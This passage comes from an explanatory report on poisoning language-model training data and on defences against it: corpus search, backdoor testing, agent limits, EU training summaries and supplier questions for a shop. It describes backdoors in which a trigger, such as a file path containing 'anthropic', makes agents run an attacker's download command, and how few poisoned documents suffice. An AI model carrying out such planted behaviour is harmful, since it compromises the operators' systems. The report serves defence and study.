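When developers publish their filters, attackers can test pages against them. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run the public tools before posting anything. In their experiment, however, pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with the original comments, so attackers may gain little from testing first.

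### Searching the corpus

A developer who hears about a poisoning campaign will want to know whether any of the poisoned text is in the training set. Until recently, researchers who studied harmful text in Common Crawl mostly examined small samples, which can easily miss 250 documents among billions. Altemir Marinas and colleagues showed in 2025 that a fairly ordinary search engine can search whole sections of FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2.

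Their tool builds an inverted index, which lists, for every word, the documents that contain it and the positions where it appears. To find a phrase, the tool compares a few of these lists instead of rereading the text. Indexing a 363-gigabyte English crawl from FineWeb took 8.6 hours and produced a 604-gigabyte index. The 634 gigabytes of German text took about eight hours. The French text, though smaller, took about 15 hours because the researchers had divided it into too few parts. In the German index, an exact-phrase search took less than a tenth of a second on average, and a search that allowed for misspellings took about 3.5 seconds.

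Such a tool can find pages by their wording, but a person still has to read them to learn which side they take. The researchers searched for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" in part of a FineWeb collection selected for educational value. Among exact matches, the top result was a page claiming that Japanese data proved the claim. The top five also included a page answering no to the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In a looser search, the first result was a parenting site explaining that there is clear evidence against it.

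Searchers also have to know what to look for. The trigger that Hu and colleagues placed was a row of ten unusual full stops from East Asian typesetting. A search engine that breaks text into words would probably drop the punctuation before indexing the page, and few people would think of searching for it. The attacker's command would be easier to find. A developer could list every web address that appears in a command to download and run a program, then investigate the common ones. An address repeated in 500,000 documents would stand out, but one repeated in 250 documents might not.

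A search can also show which training sets contain a poisoned page, so that the developer can remove it before the next training run. Removing the page does not change a model already trained on it.

### Testing a model for backdoors

One way to look for a backdoor is to choose a bad result, such as a command that downloads an unknown program, and use the model's parameters to search for inputs that make it more likely. The tester needs access to the parameters and has to guess the right result. Another way is to train a detector on the internal activity of models with known backdoors, but the detector may not recognise other kinds of backdoor. Finding nothing with either method doesn't prove that the model is clean, because the tester may have looked for the wrong thing.

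Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if its trigger comes up in the inputs they use. Hu and colleagues made their natural trigger any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would be common on Anthropic's computers. Given such a path, their largest agent issued the attacker's command about half the time on a single try. Testers using Anthropic's real folder names would probably have noticed the backdoor within a few dozen tests, while testers at another company could have run thousands and seen nothing. A buyer should therefore test a model with its own file names, products and customers' questions as well as with standard benchmarks.

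Testers should also review the agent's actions, since a score records only whether it succeeded. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries, or six in 10,000. A benchmark would count those six as ordinary wrong answers, but a list of the web addresses the agent tried to contact would show the same unfamiliar address six times.

Monitoring a model after release has a similar weakness. The NSA guidance suggests that a slow loss of accuracy usually means the world has changed since training, while a sudden loss points to an attack. This is a reasonable rule for attacks that degrade a model, but a backdoor causes no loss of accuracy until somebody uses the trigger.

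### Limiting what an agent may do

Limiting what an agent can do helps protect against a backdoor even if nobody knows the model has one. The command that Hu and colleagues planted downloads a program, which an attacker can replace at any time, so inspecting that program during testing proves little. But if the agent can connect only to approved addresses, it can't fetch the program. An operator can also run the agent on a separate machine with no passwords or customer records, and require a person to approve payments and deletions.

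An attacker might get around the address list by putting the program on a site that many companies approve, such as a public code repository. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day also tend to stop reading them. These limits don't stop a model from recommending Beanmaster, because the shop or the cook wanted it to give advice. Each restriction also prevents some useful work, such as installing a program that the user needs.

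### What the EU's training summaries reveal

Outsiders can't apply most of these checks to a closed corpus, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which is also required for free and open-source models.

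A company must name its large public datasets and its crawlers, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Small companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domain names, whichever is fewer. Companies report the amount of text only as one of three broad ranges, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens, and they can keep the exact mixture secret.

The list of domains covers only pages that the company crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that got the bean post there has to name Common Crawl but not the blog. The form also has questions about copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but none about poisoning. It is mainly meant to help people such as copyright owners enforce their rights, and is much less useful to a security team.

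The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary in the required form. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

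More summaries have appeared since. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as a source but does not specify which crawls. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It dates its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages, but OpenAI does not say who.

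In the same document, OpenAI writes that it takes steps to apply robots.txt refusals of GPTBot to web datasets that other people collected, where it can find them. The cook's refusal might therefore protect the copy in Common Crawl too, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it checks the current robots.txt file or the one from the day of the crawl.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl without a date and lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and "math sites". It has a single sentence on how Anthropic removes illegal content, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

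Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin have been collecting and grading these documents. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most had left out which version of Common Crawl they used. Without the version, nobody can look up whether a given page was in it. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. These are some of its grades:

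| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

AIAL devised the scoring method behind the letter grades, so another group might grade more leniently. But anyone can check that the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries leave out the domain names. The high grades also show that a developer can fill in the form properly, at least if it has less to hide from competitors.

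OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the company filters out material such as hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that compile personal information. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says its crawler stays out of password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt. These measures address quality, privacy and legal concerns, and neither company's summary mentions data poisoning. The companies may well do more in private. Anthropic's own researchers worked on two of the main poisoning studies, so the company knows about the problem, but a buyer can't tell from these documents what it does to its own data.

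### A shop that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose an online kitchenware shop downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, that its developer pretrained mostly on crawled text. The shop fine-tunes it on 5,000 sample conversations and uses it as an agent that answers cooking questions and issues refunds. Here is what the shop can and can't establish:

| Subject | What the shop can verify | What it must take on trust | What to ask the supplier |
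|---|---|---|---|
| The downloaded file | that its hash matches the one the supplier published | that the supplier's original was sound | Do you sign each release, and will you warn us if you withdraw one? |
| The pretraining data | the contents, if the supplier released the corpus | nearly everything, if it didn't | Which Common Crawl releases did you use, and did you keep readers' comments? |
| The filters | how they treat test pages, if the code is public | that the supplier ran them as described | If you plant harmless test documents in the raw data, how many get through? |
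| Other models involved | the names in the EU summary | that those models were clean | Which models wrote or rephrased your training text? |
| Hidden behaviour | the model's answers to the shop's own tests | that no untested trigger exists | What backdoor tests did you run, and what did they find? |
| The fine-tuning data | every example | that customers' messages are genuine | (the shop's own responsibility) |

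The shop has the most control over the last row. At 300 words each, the 5,000 conversations total 1.5 million words, which one person could read in about 100 hours. That is worth paying for, because in Souly and colleagues' tests 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a behaviour during fine-tuning. If the shop automatically added customer reviews to its training data, Beanmaster's marketers could write 90 reviews much more easily than get 250 documents into a pretraining corpus.

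The shop shouldn't rely on training with its own clean examples to remove planted behaviours, since some survive it. But it can test for a planted preference fairly easily. Staff could ask the model to compare pairs of pressure cookers, then swap the brand names and ask again. If the model still recommends Beanmaster after the swap, the preference may have been planted by a campaign, although honest enthusiasm on the web could have the same effect.

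Refunds need a limit outside the model. The shop's ordinary payment software could reject any refund larger than the original purchase and send anything above, say, £50 to a member of staff. A hidden trigger could then cost the shop some money but could not empty its account.

Choosing a different supplier would change the pretraining row the most. Apertus is fully open and its makers publish the training data, so the shop could hire someone to search it for the shop's name and every brand it sells. With Gemma 4, the shop would have to rely on Google's description of the data. Apertus may be worse at conversation, and the shop might reasonably decide that refunds with a £50 limit don't justify that loss, though a hospital or a bank might decide differently.

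The EU rules won't fill many of these gaps. Under the European Commission template, a company that modifies a model enough to count as the provider of a new one reports only the data it added and names the model it started from. A small fine-tune like the shop's would rarely count. If the original supplier's summary was vague, every company that builds on the model is left with the same vague account of the original data.

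### Whether licensed or curated data solves the problem

Many publishers argue that AI companies should train on text they have paid for, and some buyers hope, with some reason, that a model trained this way would also be safer. A licence settles the terms of use, and the seller can usually identify the text's source and date. A newspaper's editors have normally checked its articles, and an attacker would find it harder to get a false story past them than to post a comment.

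A licence gives the buyer permission to use a text, but the author can still have put false information in it. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, almost entirely for posts and comments by strangers. News sites have comment sections too, so a publisher that delivers whole pages includes readers' comments with the articles. Openly licensed collections tend to rely on Wikipedia and public code repositories, which accept contributions from nearly anyone.

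Licensed text is also scarce compared with the web. A newspaper archive of 10 million articles, at 1,000 tokens each, holds 10 billion tokens. Matching the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take 3,300 such archives. Few languages have that much professional writing, and a model trained only on newspapers and books would have little information on repairing an old dishwasher or speaking a regional dialect.

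A smaller corpus can make a successful attack worse. If 250 planted documents get into a corpus one-tenth the size, they make up ten times as large a share of it, and the share seems to matter for planted preferences and general damage. But a smaller corpus also gives the attacker fewer ways in and lets the developer check a much larger part of the text. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

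Curated text is probably most useful in the later rounds of training, where Olmo 3's developers, for example, used 100 billion tokens or fewer at a time. At that size, a developer could insist on named sources and signed files, and have people read a meaningful sample. The developer could also ask publishers for articles without the comments, which would exclude posts by Beanmaster's marketers but also useful comments, such as the one from the reader who knew how long beans take to cook in the mountains.
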